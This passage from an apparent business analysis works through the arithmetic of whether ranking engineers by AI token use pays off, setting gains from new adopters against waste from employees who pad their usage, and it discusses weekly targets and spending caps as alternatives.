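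Whether the waste is worthwhile depends on how many employees have yet to start using AI. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, each costing $4,000 a week, and 40 of them don't use AI. If a ranking persuades 20 of the 40 to start, and each becomes 5 percent more productive, the company gains $200 a week from each of them, or $4,000 in total. At the earlier estimate of $3,100 a month, each padder wastes a little over $700 a week, so the gain covers the waste from five padders but not six.

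If only 10 engineers don't use AI and the ranking persuades five of them to start, the gain is $1,000 a week, and two padders are enough to turn it into a loss. The gain could be even smaller, because the last few people to adopt a tool may have the best reasons for avoiding it.

The argument was therefore strongest for Amazon early on. In May 2026, the company said 83 percent of its engineers used Kiro, so there may have been few left to persuade.

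By this argument, a measure like the weekly target is better than a token ranking even when adoption is low. Both can get a reluctant engineer to try an AI tool, but the target doesn't reward anyone for running agents all night. A company that still wants a ranking can limit the damage with a spending cap. According to Tech Trenches, Uber later capped spending at $1,500 a month for each tool. That cap would have stopped the $3,100 padder about halfway through the month. A company with a cap would also need a way to grant exceptions for useful work.
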